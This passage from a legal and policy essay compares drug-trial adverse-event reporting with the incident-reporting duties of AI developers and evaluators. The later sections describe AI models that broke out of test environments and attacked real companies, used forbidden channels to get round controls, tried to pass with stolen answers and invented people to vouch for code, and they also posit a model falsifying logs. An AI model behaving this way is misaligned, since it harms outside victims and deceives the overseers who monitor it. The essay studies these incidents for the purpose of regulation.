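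In November 2010, a Dutch arbitration tribunal found that J&J had breached its licence agreement with Basilea and awarded Basilea about $130 million for lost payments, other damages and interest, according to The Pharma Letter's *Basilea awarded $130 million in breach of contract arbitration* (2010). BioCentury's *Arbitration panel awards $130M to Basilea* noted that US and EU regulators had both turned down the drug, partly because they doubted the trial data. J&J pointed out that the tribunal had rejected several of Basilea's other claims, according to WHYY's *J&J ordered to pay Swiss biotech $130 million*.

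ICON managed the trials, ICON and J&J both answered to the FDA, and J&J had to pay Basilea. J&J's spokesman told Pink Sheet that Basilea had hired ICON, but PharmaTimes' *ICON gets FDA warning over antibiotic study management* (2009) repeated reports that J&J had done the outsourcing. The dates give J&J's version some support, because ICON says it started work in 2004, before J&J took over the trials in February 2005.

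### Should the sponsor's duty be impossible to delegate?

The argument against letting sponsors transfer a reporting duty by contract starts from the sponsor's position in the trial. The sponsor sees all the data, can stop the trial, chooses the contractor, and gives the regulator a single point of contact. The duty should rest with the sponsor because it is the party best able to notice that a report is due and to act on it. If sponsors could transfer the duty, they would also be tempted to pass it to whichever contractor would accept it most cheaply, regardless of how well that contractor could perform it.

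A sponsor is entitled to all the trial data but may not check them. In the same month as J&J's letter, the FDA warned Pfizer that monitors in its trials of the antipsychotic Geodon had failed to recognise or report overdoses in 13 children, according to Getz. Some sponsors are barely able to check. Doug Peddicord, who led the CROs' trade association, told Pink Sheet that a small biotech company may have almost no infrastructure of its own because its CROs have it all. He concluded that regulating only through the sponsor made much less sense than it had when most sponsors were large drug companies.

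His point is a good reason to regulate CROs as well, but not to release the sponsor from its duty to report. A company with three employees and a promising drug has chosen to outsource its safety review. If it must keep the duty to report, it has a reason to employ at least one person who can understand what the CRO sends.

**The sponsor can stop the trial.** This premise is the best supported. Under the US regulation, a sponsor that finds an unreasonable and significant risk to participants must stop the trials that pose it within five working days, and tell the FDA, the ethics committees and the investigators. It can also stop shipping the drug to an investigator who breaks the rules. A CRO that manages the sites usually has less control over the whole programme, though an American sponsor could transfer even the duty to stop a trial.

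Still, the power to stop a trial mainly shows that the sponsor must hear about problems quickly, not that the sponsor must be the one to tell the regulator. The FDA can also suspend a trial, and a report from a CRO would inform it just as well.

**The sponsor does not always choose the contractor.** A company that must answer for a contractor's mistakes has good reason to choose a careful one. But if J&J's account is right, it inherited ICON from Basilea. A CRO may also pick its own subcontractors. And under ICH E6(R3), investigators have the final say on whether a service provider the sponsor has hired is suitable to support the trial, according to the Clinical Trials Toolkit's *Summary of Key Changes in the ICH E6 (R3) Guidelines*.

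The premise works better if it is about the sponsor's control over a contractor after the contractor has been chosen. J&J may not have picked ICON, but once it had taken over the trials it could have audited ICON's work, asked for changes or looked for a replacement. The same applies to subcontractors if the sponsor insists on a contract that requires its approval of them.

**The regulator needs a single point of contact.** Without one, each company can refer the regulator to the next, as in the finger-pointing Ball complains about, and an urgent question may take weeks to answer. The EU regulation requires co-sponsors to choose one of themselves as the contact point. A sponsor based outside the EU generally needs a legal representative inside it, who receives all official communications on the sponsor's behalf.

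However, regulators can have a single point of contact even when more than one party is responsible. European co-sponsors can divide their responsibilities and still have one contact point, and the FDA was able to write to both J&J and ICON. The need for a single contact point supports a rule that the sponsor must always be available to answer, but it is no reason to excuse the CRO.

Another objection is cost. Getz feared that new rules would make sponsors rethink outsourcing altogether, because a main attraction of hiring a CRO is not needing staff to shadow it. He cited Tufts studies that linked heavy use of CROs with faster trials of comparable quality. If those findings hold, regulators should be wary of making sponsors repeat their contractors' work. But a sponsor can answer for a CRO's work without repeating it, as an employer answers for its staff. It needs to choose the CRO well,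 check a sample of the work and make sure that it hears about problems.

### When only the contractor knows

A reporting duty that rests on the sponsor alone is hardest to defend when the sponsor does not know about the problem and so cannot report it. Imagine that a CRO's monitor visits a site and finds that the same nurse recorded two infusions for the same minute, in different patients. The monitor tells a manager, who realises that the CRO's own staff should have caught this months ago and decides to say nothing until the next contract is signed. In July 2026, Irregular found OpenAI's incident before OpenAI did and was briefly the only party to know about it, though it passed the news on.

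A regulator could still punish a sponsor that didn't know its data were bad. That would encourage other sponsors to audit their contractors, and the European rule roughly allows it, since the sponsor remains responsible for the data's reliability. But punishment comes after the event, and while the trial is running, only the CRO's staff could raise the alarm, so they need their own duty to report.

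ICH E6(R3) requires a CRO to tell the sponsor about serious incidents, and that duty is mostly enough, however the contract describes "safety monitoring". But it fails if the CRO hides its own mistake or the sponsor does not act on the report. Under the US rule, a CRO may also have to report directly to the FDA, but only if it has accepted that obligation in writing, and a CRO worried about liability could decline to accept it. Article 71 contains no such duty for contractors.

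The sponsor should therefore remain responsible, but it should not be the only party with a duty to report. A contractor should always have to tell the sponsor about a problem. It should also have to tell the regulator if the sponsor does not act, or if it has good reason to think that the sponsor is concealing the problem. The regulator would receive some duplicate reports, and some false alarms from contractors who had seen only part of the data. Sorting through these would take staff time, but without them the regulator would have to rely on a sponsor that may not know there is anything to report.

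## What must be reported, and when the clock starts

People with a duty to report need to know which events it covers and how long they have. Drug regulators define the events that need an urgent report and set deadlines that run from the day a particular party learns of one. When a contractor learns of a problem before its client does, which party's knowledge starts the clock can matter as much as the length of the deadline.

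### Serious, suspected and unexpected

Suppose a 70-year-old man in a trial of a new painkiller has a clot in a brain artery and spends a week in hospital. Like the liver damage described earlier, this adverse event needs an urgent report to the regulator only if it is serious, unexpected and plausibly caused by the drug. An event that meets all three conditions is called a suspected unexpected serious adverse reaction, or SUSAR.

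Seriousness depends on the outcome, not on how bad the symptoms feel. The clot is serious because it put the man in hospital. A migraine can be severe without being serious. Under the US rule, eCFR's *IND safety reporting* (investigational new drug), doctors may also count an event as serious if it could have led to death, disability or a hospital stay if untreated, such as an allergic attack that needs intensive care in an emergency room. "Life-threatening" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. The event must have put the patient at immediate risk of death as it happened, so one that might have killed him in a more severe form does not qualify. Life-threatening reactions have a shorter reporting deadline.

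The US and EU rules differ on who decides whether the drug caused the harm. In the United States, the sponsor reports the clot only if there is evidence that the painkiller caused it, and one clot in an elderly man is weak evidence. Under Annex III of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), a sponsor may not downgrade an investigator's view that the drug could be the cause. If the sponsor disagrees, it must send the report with both opinions. The sponsor could therefore have to report the same clot to European regulators but not to the FDA.

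The European rule guards against a sponsor dismissing bad news about its own product, but it also means that some reports will rest on little more than one doctor's suspicion. American sponsors have less freedom in judging seriousness, because an event counts as serious if either the investigator or the sponsor thinks it is.

An event can also be unexpected because it is more specific than anything in the sponsor's brochure. Under the US rule, a clot in a brain artery is unexpected if the brochure mentions only strokes in general. The sponsor can therefore reduce its reporting by listing more reactions, so that fewer are unexpected.

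Both sets of rules limit which reactions a sponsor can treat as expected. An American sponsor can't treat a reaction as expected merely because similar drugs cause it. In the EU, the list of expected reactions must be based on reactions that people have already had to the active substance. The version in force when the event occurred applies, so a sponsor that adds brain clots to its list the week after the man falls ill must still report his case.

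If the trial is blinded, an EU sponsor that suspects a SUSAR must find out whether the man took the painkiller or a placebo. It unblinds only his treatment and keeps the answer from the people running the trial and analysing its results. In trials of diseases that often kill, unblinding every death could ruin the trial, so the protocol should specify which serious events the sponsor will treat as part of the disease and leave out of urgent reporting.

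These conditions suit single cases, but sponsors must also report some risks that show up in other ways. An American sponsor must report worrying findings from animal tests or other people's studies, and any clinically important rise in the rate of a known serious reaction. Under Article 53 of the European Union regulation, sponsors have 15 days to report unexpected events that change a trial's balance of benefit and risk but are not SUSARs.

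### From the investigator to the regulator

The investigator reports first and applies almost none of these conditions. In the EU, the investigator must tell the sponsor within 24 hours of learning of a serious adverse event, unless the protocol exempts that kind of event (Article 41). In the US, section 312.64 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires the investigator to report "immediately". According to OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting*, the FDA takes this to mean as soon as feasible and generally within one calendar day, so the two limits are now much the same.

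The sponsor then has 7 or 15 days to report, depending on the danger to the patient. Article 42, in the chapter *Safety Reporting in the Context of a Clinical Trial*, sets the European limits, and section 312.32 sets the American ones.

| Report | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator to sponsor, serious adverse event | 24 hours after the investigator learns of it | Immediately |
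| Sponsor to regulator, fatal or life-threatening SUSAR | 7 days after the sponsor becomes aware of it | 7 days after the sponsor first receives the information |
| Sponsor to regulator, any other SUSAR | 15 days after the sponsor becomes aware of it | 15 days after the sponsor determines that it must report |

These are all calendar days. If an EU investigator takes the full 24 hours to report a life-threatening reaction and the sponsor takes the full week, the regulator hears about it by the eighth day.

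A week is often too short to work out what happened, and the EU rules don't require the sponsor to do so that quickly. The first report needs only numbers identifying the trial, a patient identified by a code, someone who reported the event, the reaction, the suspected drug and a view on the cause. If the report of a fatal or life-threatening reaction is incomplete after seven days, the sponsor has another eight to complete it. After receiving significant new information, the sponsor has 15 days to send a follow-up report.

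The deadline can also shorten. Suppose the man's doctors first judge that the clot does not threaten his life, so the sponsor has 15 days to report it. If he dies on day 5 and the sponsor learns of his death that day, it has seven days from then, so the report is due on day 12.

The duty to report continues after the trial ends. An EU investigator must report a serious adverse event that comes to light later if the drug may have caused it, but doesn't have to keep looking for adverse events. The sponsor must also report any SUSAR it learns of after the trial. A similar rule would matter in AI testing, because Anthropic found one of the Irregular incidents more than six months after it happened.

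### Serious breaches

The rules on adverse events apply once a patient has become ill. Article 52 of the EU regulation separately requires sponsors to report serious breaches of the regulation or the trial protocol, even if every patient is well. The sponsor must notify the countries concerned within seven days of becoming aware of the breach. A breach is serious if it is likely to have a significant effect on participants' safety and rights, or on the reliability of the data.

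The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline for the notification of serious breaches of Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2023) gives examples of breaches that sponsors must report and breaches that they need not. If a patient takes a pill two days after its expiry date, but the drug is still stable and nothing else goes wrong, the sponsor does not have to report it. Serious breaches, which must be reported, include systematic dosing errors, even if no patient reacts badly, and a software fault that reveals which treatment half the patients in one arm of a blinded trial are receiving.

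Failing to report can be a serious breach. In one of the agency's examples, a sponsor misunderstood the rules and classed reactions as expected because they were common in people with the disease, so it under-reported a large number of SUSARs. By contrast, an investigator who fails to report one serious adverse event has not normally committed a serious breach if the failure puts no other patient at risk and is not part of a pattern.

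Suspected breaches are harder to handle, because the sponsor has to notify only actual serious breaches and may need to investigate before it knows whether it has one. That could become an excuse for delay, so the agency says the investigation must not extend the seven days. A sponsor with reasonable grounds for believing a serious breach has occurred should report it, and investigate at the same time or afterwards.

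The threshold is even lower for fraud, where the agency expects sponsors to report every concern about a potential case. In one example, a sponsor twice found problems at the same trial site, and the second time there were signs of fraud in recruiting patients. The agency considers the case reportable even though the evidence was not conclusive. The case later led to legal action against the organisation.

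The sponsor's contracts should require everyone involved in the trial to report a possible serious breach to the sponsor immediately. A sponsor can also delegate the assessment of breaches to a CRO, and the two may then disagree about whether a breach is serious. If the sponsor decides not to notify the agency, the agency expects a record of both positions and of the sponsor's reasons. That record doesn't alert the agency at the time, though an inspector may find it years later.

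This second category would be useful in AI testing. If the UK AI Security Institute had to report only actual harm, it might have had nothing to report from the near misses in its July tests. Under a rule modelled on serious breaches, their likely effect on outsiders would be enough to require a report.

### Whose knowledge counts

Depending on the deadline in the table, the clock starts when the sponsor receives the information, becomes aware of the reaction, or determines that it must report. These moments can be far apart. A data file may arrive on a Friday and go unread until Tuesday, and the sponsor's doctors may need another week to agree on what it means.

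The EU rules close part of this gap. Under Annex III, day 0 is the day the sponsor receives the basic items needed for a first report, so "aware" means roughly the same as "in possession of the information". The American rule for reactions that are not life-threatening is looser, because the 15 days start only when the sponsor makes its determination. The sponsor must review safety information "promptly", but the rule sets no deadline in days for that review.

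The regulation counts the 15 days from when the sponsor determines that the information must be reported, but an FDA web page on safety reports counts them from when the sponsor first receives the information. A sponsor that takes ten days to decide would have 25 days from receipt under the regulation but only 15 under the web page. The regulation is binding, though a cautious sponsor would work to the earlier date.

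Under these trial rules, a contractor learning of the event starts the sponsor's clock only if the contractor has taken over the sponsor's duty. The EU has been stricter about medicines already on sale. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* covers the monitoring of approved medicines for side effects. Its 2014 version starts the clock as soon as the basic information reaches anyone working for the company that holds the licence, "including medical representatives and contractors", even on a weekend or public holiday.

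In a patient support programme, a company offers patients help with taking its medicine. The definition used by the European Medicines Agency includes programmes in which another firm talks to the patients on the company's behalf. If a patient tells that firm's nurse on a Saturday about a seizure after taking the medicine, the company's 15 days start that day, even if none of its own employees hears about the call for a week. The nurse may see the job as giving advice and not know that the call has started a legal deadline.

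The agency has since replaced the 2014 version, but companies still seem to treat contractors as part of their reporting system. Under the guideline from EPHMRA (2026), a pharmaceutical market research association, subcontractors and other third parties have the same reporting obligations as a company's own staff. This includes people who run surveys and work outside any medical department.

### A contractor that knows four days before its client

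Suppose a CRO learns of an unexpected, life-threatening reaction on day 0 and tells the sponsor on day 4. The sponsor's doctors decide on day 9 that the reaction is reportable. The table shows the sponsor's due date from each starting point, for a 7-day limit and for the 15-day limit that would apply if the reaction were less dangerous.

| The clock starts when | 7-day report due | 15-day report due |
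|---|---|---|
| The CRO learns of the reaction, day 0 | Day 7 | Day 15 |
| The sponsor learns of it, day 4 | Day 11 | Day 19 |
| The sponsor decides that it is reportable, day 9 | Day 16 | Day 24 |

For a life-threatening reaction in a trial, the report would normally be due on day 11 under both US and EU rules. In the United States, it would be due on day 7 if the CRO had taken on the sponsor's reporting duty in writing, because the CRO would then have to meet the sponsor's deadline itself. Day 16 is hypothetical, because neither system lets the sponsor wait for its own decision when a patient's life is at risk.

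If the clock starts with the CRO, the sponsor has only three days left when it hears the news. It therefore has a strong reason to demand fast reports from its contractors and to check that they can deliver them. But the rule can be harsh on the sponsor, because if the CRO waits until day 8, the deadline has passed before the sponsor knows there is one. A slow CRO may also be tempted to record a later discovery date to avoid a dispute with its client.

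Starting the clock when the sponsor learns of a case is fairer to the sponsor, but the CRO's delay then doesn't count towards the deadline, so the deadline gives the sponsor no reason to want to hear sooner. The sponsor might even prefer the CRO to collect several cases and send them together, which would be convenient for both companies but bad for the patients still taking the drug.

Starting the clock when the sponsor decides that a case is reportable gives the sponsor time to discard cases that would be uninformative to the regulator. But it would be a poor rule for an urgent danger, because the organisation facing the deadline could postpone it by taking longer to decide.

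It may be better to give the contractor its own short deadline, like the investigator's 24 hours, and start the sponsor's clock when the sponsor is told. In the example, the CRO would have had to tell the sponsor by day 1, and the regulator would have had the report by day 8. If the CRO still waited until day 4, the report would be due on day 11, but the CRO would clearly be responsible for the three-day delay.

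This works only if someone can check the dates. An EU report on a SUSAR must include the date the original source first provided information and the date of the latest information. The regulator can then see a long gap even if the sponsor reported on time. The public accounts of the Irregular incidents don't give an equivalent first date, so we can work out how quickly OpenAI acted but not how long the information took to reach it.

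Each of these clocks also depends on somebody noticing the event. If the monitors in Pfizer's Geodon trials did not recognise the overdoses, even a rule that counted their knowledge would not have started the clock.

A rule based on receipt is stricter than one based on awareness, because a company can receive information that nobody reads. The evidence of Claude's intrusions was in transcripts that Anthropic's staff had not examined. If having the transcripts counted as receipt, the clock would have started in January for one incident and in April for another, and Anthropic would have missed any deadline measured in days. That seems too strict for a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts. But if the clock starts only when a person understands the event, developers have a reason not to look, unless they must also review the records they hold.

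### Too many reports

Short deadlines and broad definitions create a risk that regulators and doctors will receive more reports than they can use. A sponsor breaks the law if it withholds a report that later turns out to matter, but faces relatively minor consequences for sending an unnecessary one, so it will usually report when in doubt.

Much of the burden falls on investigators, because the sponsor also sends each American safety report to every investigator using the drug. If there are 200 investigators and the sponsor files 50 reports a year, it sends out 10,000 copies, and each investigator receives about one a week. If most of the reports concern events that the drug did not cause, a busy doctor will soon stop reading them closely, including the one that describes a new danger.

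The FDA tried to reduce this problem in guidance it finalised in December 2025. According to RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), a summary from an association of quality professionals, the guidance clarifies which events should trigger a report. The aim is to cut reports of events that do not reflect a real change in risk. The FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025) also contains recommendations on the two provisions that require sponsors to assess pooled data. Pooling is slower than reporting single cases because the sponsor has to wait until enough patients have had the event to compare the groups.

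Under the European ban on downgrading an investigator's opinion, by contrast, regulators accept more doubtful reports so that sponsors cannot quietly drop inconvenient ones. The better approach depends partly on how far the regulator trusts sponsors' judgement and partly on how many reports its staff can read.

AI developers would face this choice on a much larger scale. No authority could use a report on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic picked out for closer review. But a single case of a model breaking into a stranger's server is enough to justify a report. Like liver injury in a drug trial, it is rare enough, and its cause is clear enough, that a developer can recognise it without pooled figures.

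## What AI incident laws require, and of whom

Three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents, and the EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty. All four laws put the duty on the developer, not the evaluator. The state laws define a reportable incident so narrowly that the break-ins during Irregular's tests would probably not have qualified.

### The laws side by side

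The state laws share most of their wording. Each applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires it to report any "critical safety incident" involving one of its models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the developer 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul's first proposed changes to New York's bill would have extended its deadline to 15 days, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

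The EU's reporting duty, in Article 55 of the AI Act, applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act sets no deadline in days, but the safety chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice does. Providers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
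| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovering it | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination that one has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
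| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
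| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Providers that signed it | Serious incident involving their model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | As for Article 55 | Voluntary |

In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York passed its law in 2025 and replaced most of the text with an amendment signed on 27 March 2026, according to PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*. Illinois followed in July, but some of its duties, including an annual audit, do not begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's reporting duty was therefore the only state one in force when the Irregular incidents came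 to light.

A report to a state can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The official form also includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model. This resembles the bare first report of a drug reaction, but a drug sponsor in the EU must follow up when it learns something significant, while an AI developer only "may" amend its report. New York's new office could close this gap because it can require more information after an incident.

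Only large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, face fines for failing to report. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for a company with billions in revenue, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit by the state's Attorney General may be a stronger deterrent.

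It is uncertain how long the state laws will last. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that overrides it, but Congress does not appear to have passed one by early December 2026. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, according to the Office of Rep. Matsui's *Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order* (2025). Supporters then tried to add a similar measure to a defence bill and seem to have failed, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported. President Trump has ordered the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws, but his executive order cannot overturn them without a court ruling or an act of Congress.

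Members of Congress have proposed bills that would create national reporting duties, including *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) and a bill that, according to PYMNTS, would give developers seven days to notify the Commerce Department. All three state laws allow developers to comply by following an equivalent federal rule, if one exists.

### Why none of these laws binds an evaluator

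A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. This definition does not cover Irregular, METR or Apollo Research, because they tested models that other companies had trained. In the EU, a provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. This definition also excludes evaluators.

An evaluator with deep access might retrain a model so that it stops refusing requests. This would not make the evaluator a frontier developer in California or New York, where a developer must have used, or intend to use, the full 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is less clear. It covers anyone who "trains" a frontier model with enough computing power, and the total includes both the original training run and later changes. Someone could argue that an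 evaluator who fine-tunes a finished model has trained a frontier model. I doubt the legislature meant this, because the Act counts only changes that "the developer applies".

Government institutes are even further outside the rules. The definitions of "person" in New York and Illinois end with "any other nongovernmental organization", which seems to exclude public bodies. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a contract for a classified government test barred the developer from telling a state office about an incident, the contract would prevail.

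None of the state laws has an equivalent of the American drug rule on transferring obligations. A developer could pay its evaluator to draft the reports, but the state would still hold the developer responsible if no report arrived. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) does, however, preserve a large developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for the harm an incident caused. OpenAI could use that provision to blame Irregular for a break-in, but probably not to excuse its own failure to report one.

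The Illinois audit comes closest to giving an outside organisation a reporting role. From 2028, every large developer must pay an independent auditor to examine its compliance each year and write a report. The developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report and send that version to the state. The auditor has no duty to report an incident, even one it discovers during the audit.

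The audit may not check whether the developer has reported its incidents. The Act's text on the audit refers to the requirements "of this Section", and incident reporting is in a different section, although Latham & Watkins say the audit covers compliance with the whole Act. The auditor might still discover a missed report indirectly, because the audited section requires developers to follow their own published procedures for responding to critical safety incidents.

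Evaluators may report voluntarily. All three states must provide a way for the public to report a critical safety incident, and the laws don't bar evaluators from using it. Officials must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. The laws also don't release an evaluator from a confidentiality agreement with its client.

### Taking the definition apart

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It can be any of four things:

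- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
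- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply this definition to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. They point out that three of its four categories require a kind of actual harm that nobody suffered. That leaves deception, which they divide into three elements.

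The models may have deceived OpenAI. They bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may have just been using every available means to solve the task, and in July there was no public evidence that they had tried to hide what they were doing. The unsanctioned message board that METR later described is further evidence that the models were getting round OpenAI's controls, though an agent can use a forbidden channel without hiding it.

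**Was it outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour?** Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks in a controlled environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, had not designed the test to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. The exception thus covers only tests of deception, not everything that happens during a test.

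The hardest element to satisfy is that the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking ability makes a model potentially more dangerous, but most improvements in capability also do that.

I think the third element is closer to being met than they suggest. The legal test is what the incident demonstrates about the risk, and the incident itself need not be catastrophic. These models found an unknown software flaw, escaped and attacked a company without any human telling them to. That is evidence about two of the dangers in the definition, autonomous cyberattacks and evading control. Still, the developer decides whether to file, and could reasonably conclude that the evidence falls short.

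Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer may have to investigate an incident to tell whether it is reportable, even though the purpose of reporting is to get that information. Drug regulators avoid this problem by asking for a report on reasonable grounds and an investigation afterwards. The 72-hour laws use the words "reasonable belief", but the developer must reasonably believe that every element of a reportable incident is present.

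### The same test in a contractor's environment

A developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its frontier models, wherever the test takes place. This includes incidents involving an unreleased model running on a contractor's machines. Under the state laws, giving a model to an evaluator does not count as "deploying" it, so the developer need not publish the transparency report required for a public release, but the incident rules apply whether or not the model has been deployed.

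The incidents during Irregular's tests fail to qualify for other reasons. The known harm is stolen credentials, exposed data and compromised systems, which rules out the three categories that require death, injury or catastrophe. On deception, Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that Anthropic's prompts told the models they had no internet access but did not limit where they could look. The connection was open by mistake, and using it did not deceive the company that should have closed it.

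The definition covers only deception "against the frontier developer". In the PyPI case, if Claude deceived anyone, it was the registry and its users. The deception was clearer in the UK AI Security Institute's incident, where the model invented people to vouch for its code, but the target was the maintainer of a public software project. A model can therefore lie to third parties without creating a reportable incident, unless the lies lead to catastrophic harm or to an injury in one of the other categories.

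A harder case would be a model that alters the contractor's logs so that a successful break-in looks like a failed attempt. The definition refers to the controls or monitoring "of its frontier developer", but these logs belong to the contractor. If the developer relies on them and has a contractual right to see them, they are arguably part of its monitoring too. On a stricter reading, the model has deceived only the contractor, and there is nothing to report. The state laws don't address the point. The broader reading is more sensible, because otherwise a developer could avoid having to report some of the most alarming behaviour by outsourcing the test.

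The official form has a similar gap. It includes a question about whether the incident involved "internal use" of a model, but none of the laws defines the term. It is therefore unclear whether a contractor's test counts, since another company is running the model but the public has no access to it.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in some ways, because it includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An intrusion that exposes personal data could therefore qualify even if no one is hurt. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. But Article 2 of the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. If a sealed test of an unreleased model accidentally reaches the internet,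 it is hard to say whether the exclusion applies.

### When the contractor finds out first

Suppose a critical safety incident occurs during a contractor's test. The contractor's engineers understand it on Monday 1 March 2027 and tell the developer on Friday 5 March. If only the developer's knowledge counts, its report is due in Illinois on Monday 8 March and in California on 20 March. If the contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's, the report is due in Illinois on Thursday 4 March, the day before the developer hears about the incident, and in California on 16 March.

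In Illinois, the reporting period starts when "the frontier developer" learns the facts, which favours the later date. California's law requires a developer to report within 15 days of "discovering" the incident, which most naturally means that the developer itself must discover it. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the period either when the developer learns enough facts, as in Illinois, or upon "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred". It does not specify who must make that determination. A contractor's finding might be enough, although a court would probably expect the determination to come from the company with the duty to report.

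None of the three laws directly addresses a contractor's knowledge. General American legal principles often treat what an agent learns in the course of its work as known to the company it works for. Whether an evaluator is an agent would depend on the contract and on how much the developer controls the work. Irregular was arguably an agent because its clients relied on it to run the test environment, so it was well placed to see a fault there. But evaluators are supposed to be independent, and greater independence makes an evaluator look less like an agent.

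Lawmakers could have settled whose knowledge counts as the developer's, as US health-privacy rules do for hospitals. Under those rules, a hospital counts as knowing about a data breach once one of its employees or agents knows, or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. The AI laws have no such provision, and they don't specify which of the developer's own staff has to know. It is therefore unclear whether a message that arrives in a test manager's inbox on a Friday evening starts the 72-hour reporting period.

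The delay from Monday to Friday breaks none of these laws, because they don't require the contractor to tell the developer anything. Only a contract between the two can create that duty. Lowenstein Sandler advise companies to check whether their agreements with evaluation firms require notice of incidents that begin in the firm's environment and reach their own, including where they have no direct relationship with the firm. This is good advice for a developer but little use to an affected outsider, who is unlikely to have a contract with an evaluator it has never heard of.

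### Data-breach law

EU data-protection law places a reporting duty on contractors. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours from becoming aware to tell the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Guidance from the EU's data-protection authorities treats the controller as aware once the processor has informed it.

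This is close to the arrangement that would work best for drug trials, in which the contractor and its client have separate duties. Its main weakness is that the processor's deadline is not a fixed number of hours.

However, the rule may have covered little of the data in the Irregular cases. An evaluator is a processor only if it handles personal data for the developer. The targets in these tests were fictional, and Anthropic said the tests ran on infrastructure separate from its customer data. The real data belonged to the companies that Claude broke into. If those companies held personal data covered by EU law, they were its controllers. Irregular was not their processor, so the breach rule did not require it to tell them.

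Oddly, this means the victim may have to file the report. For a company that had not noticed the intrusion, the 72 hours would have started around when Anthropic contacted it. Similarly, American state breach laws generally require a company that owns personal data to notify the people affected, and a company that holds the data for someone else to notify the owner.

An evaluator could acquire duties of its own if a model copies customer records from a stranger's database and the records end up in the test transcripts. The evaluator and developer would then be storing personal data that they never meant to collect, and a regulator might treat one or both of them as controllers of those copies. They would have to protect the data and report any later leak of it, but those duties would not clearly include reporting the original break-in.

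### Computer-misuse law

Laws against hacking apply to everyone, including evaluators. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. Liability under both laws depends on a person's state of mind. Anthropic and Irregular reported that they did not know the connection was open, and the model that did the hacking is not a legal person, so a prosecution over the first accident would be difficult.

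A case against an evaluator would be easier to make if it knew its models were reaching real companies and started another run anyway, because it could no longer claim ignorance. This is a strong reason to stop testing as soon as anyone suspects a fault.

Neither law requires anyone to report an intrusion, and they may discourage it. A company that tells strangers its model was in their systems gives them evidence for a lawsuit, and American law allows some victims of hacking to sue for their losses. The state AI laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but unlike the drug rules, none of them provides that a report is not an admission.

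Under hacking laws, an affected outsider can at least report an intrusion to law enforcement, but only if it notices the intrusion. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

### Voluntary commitments

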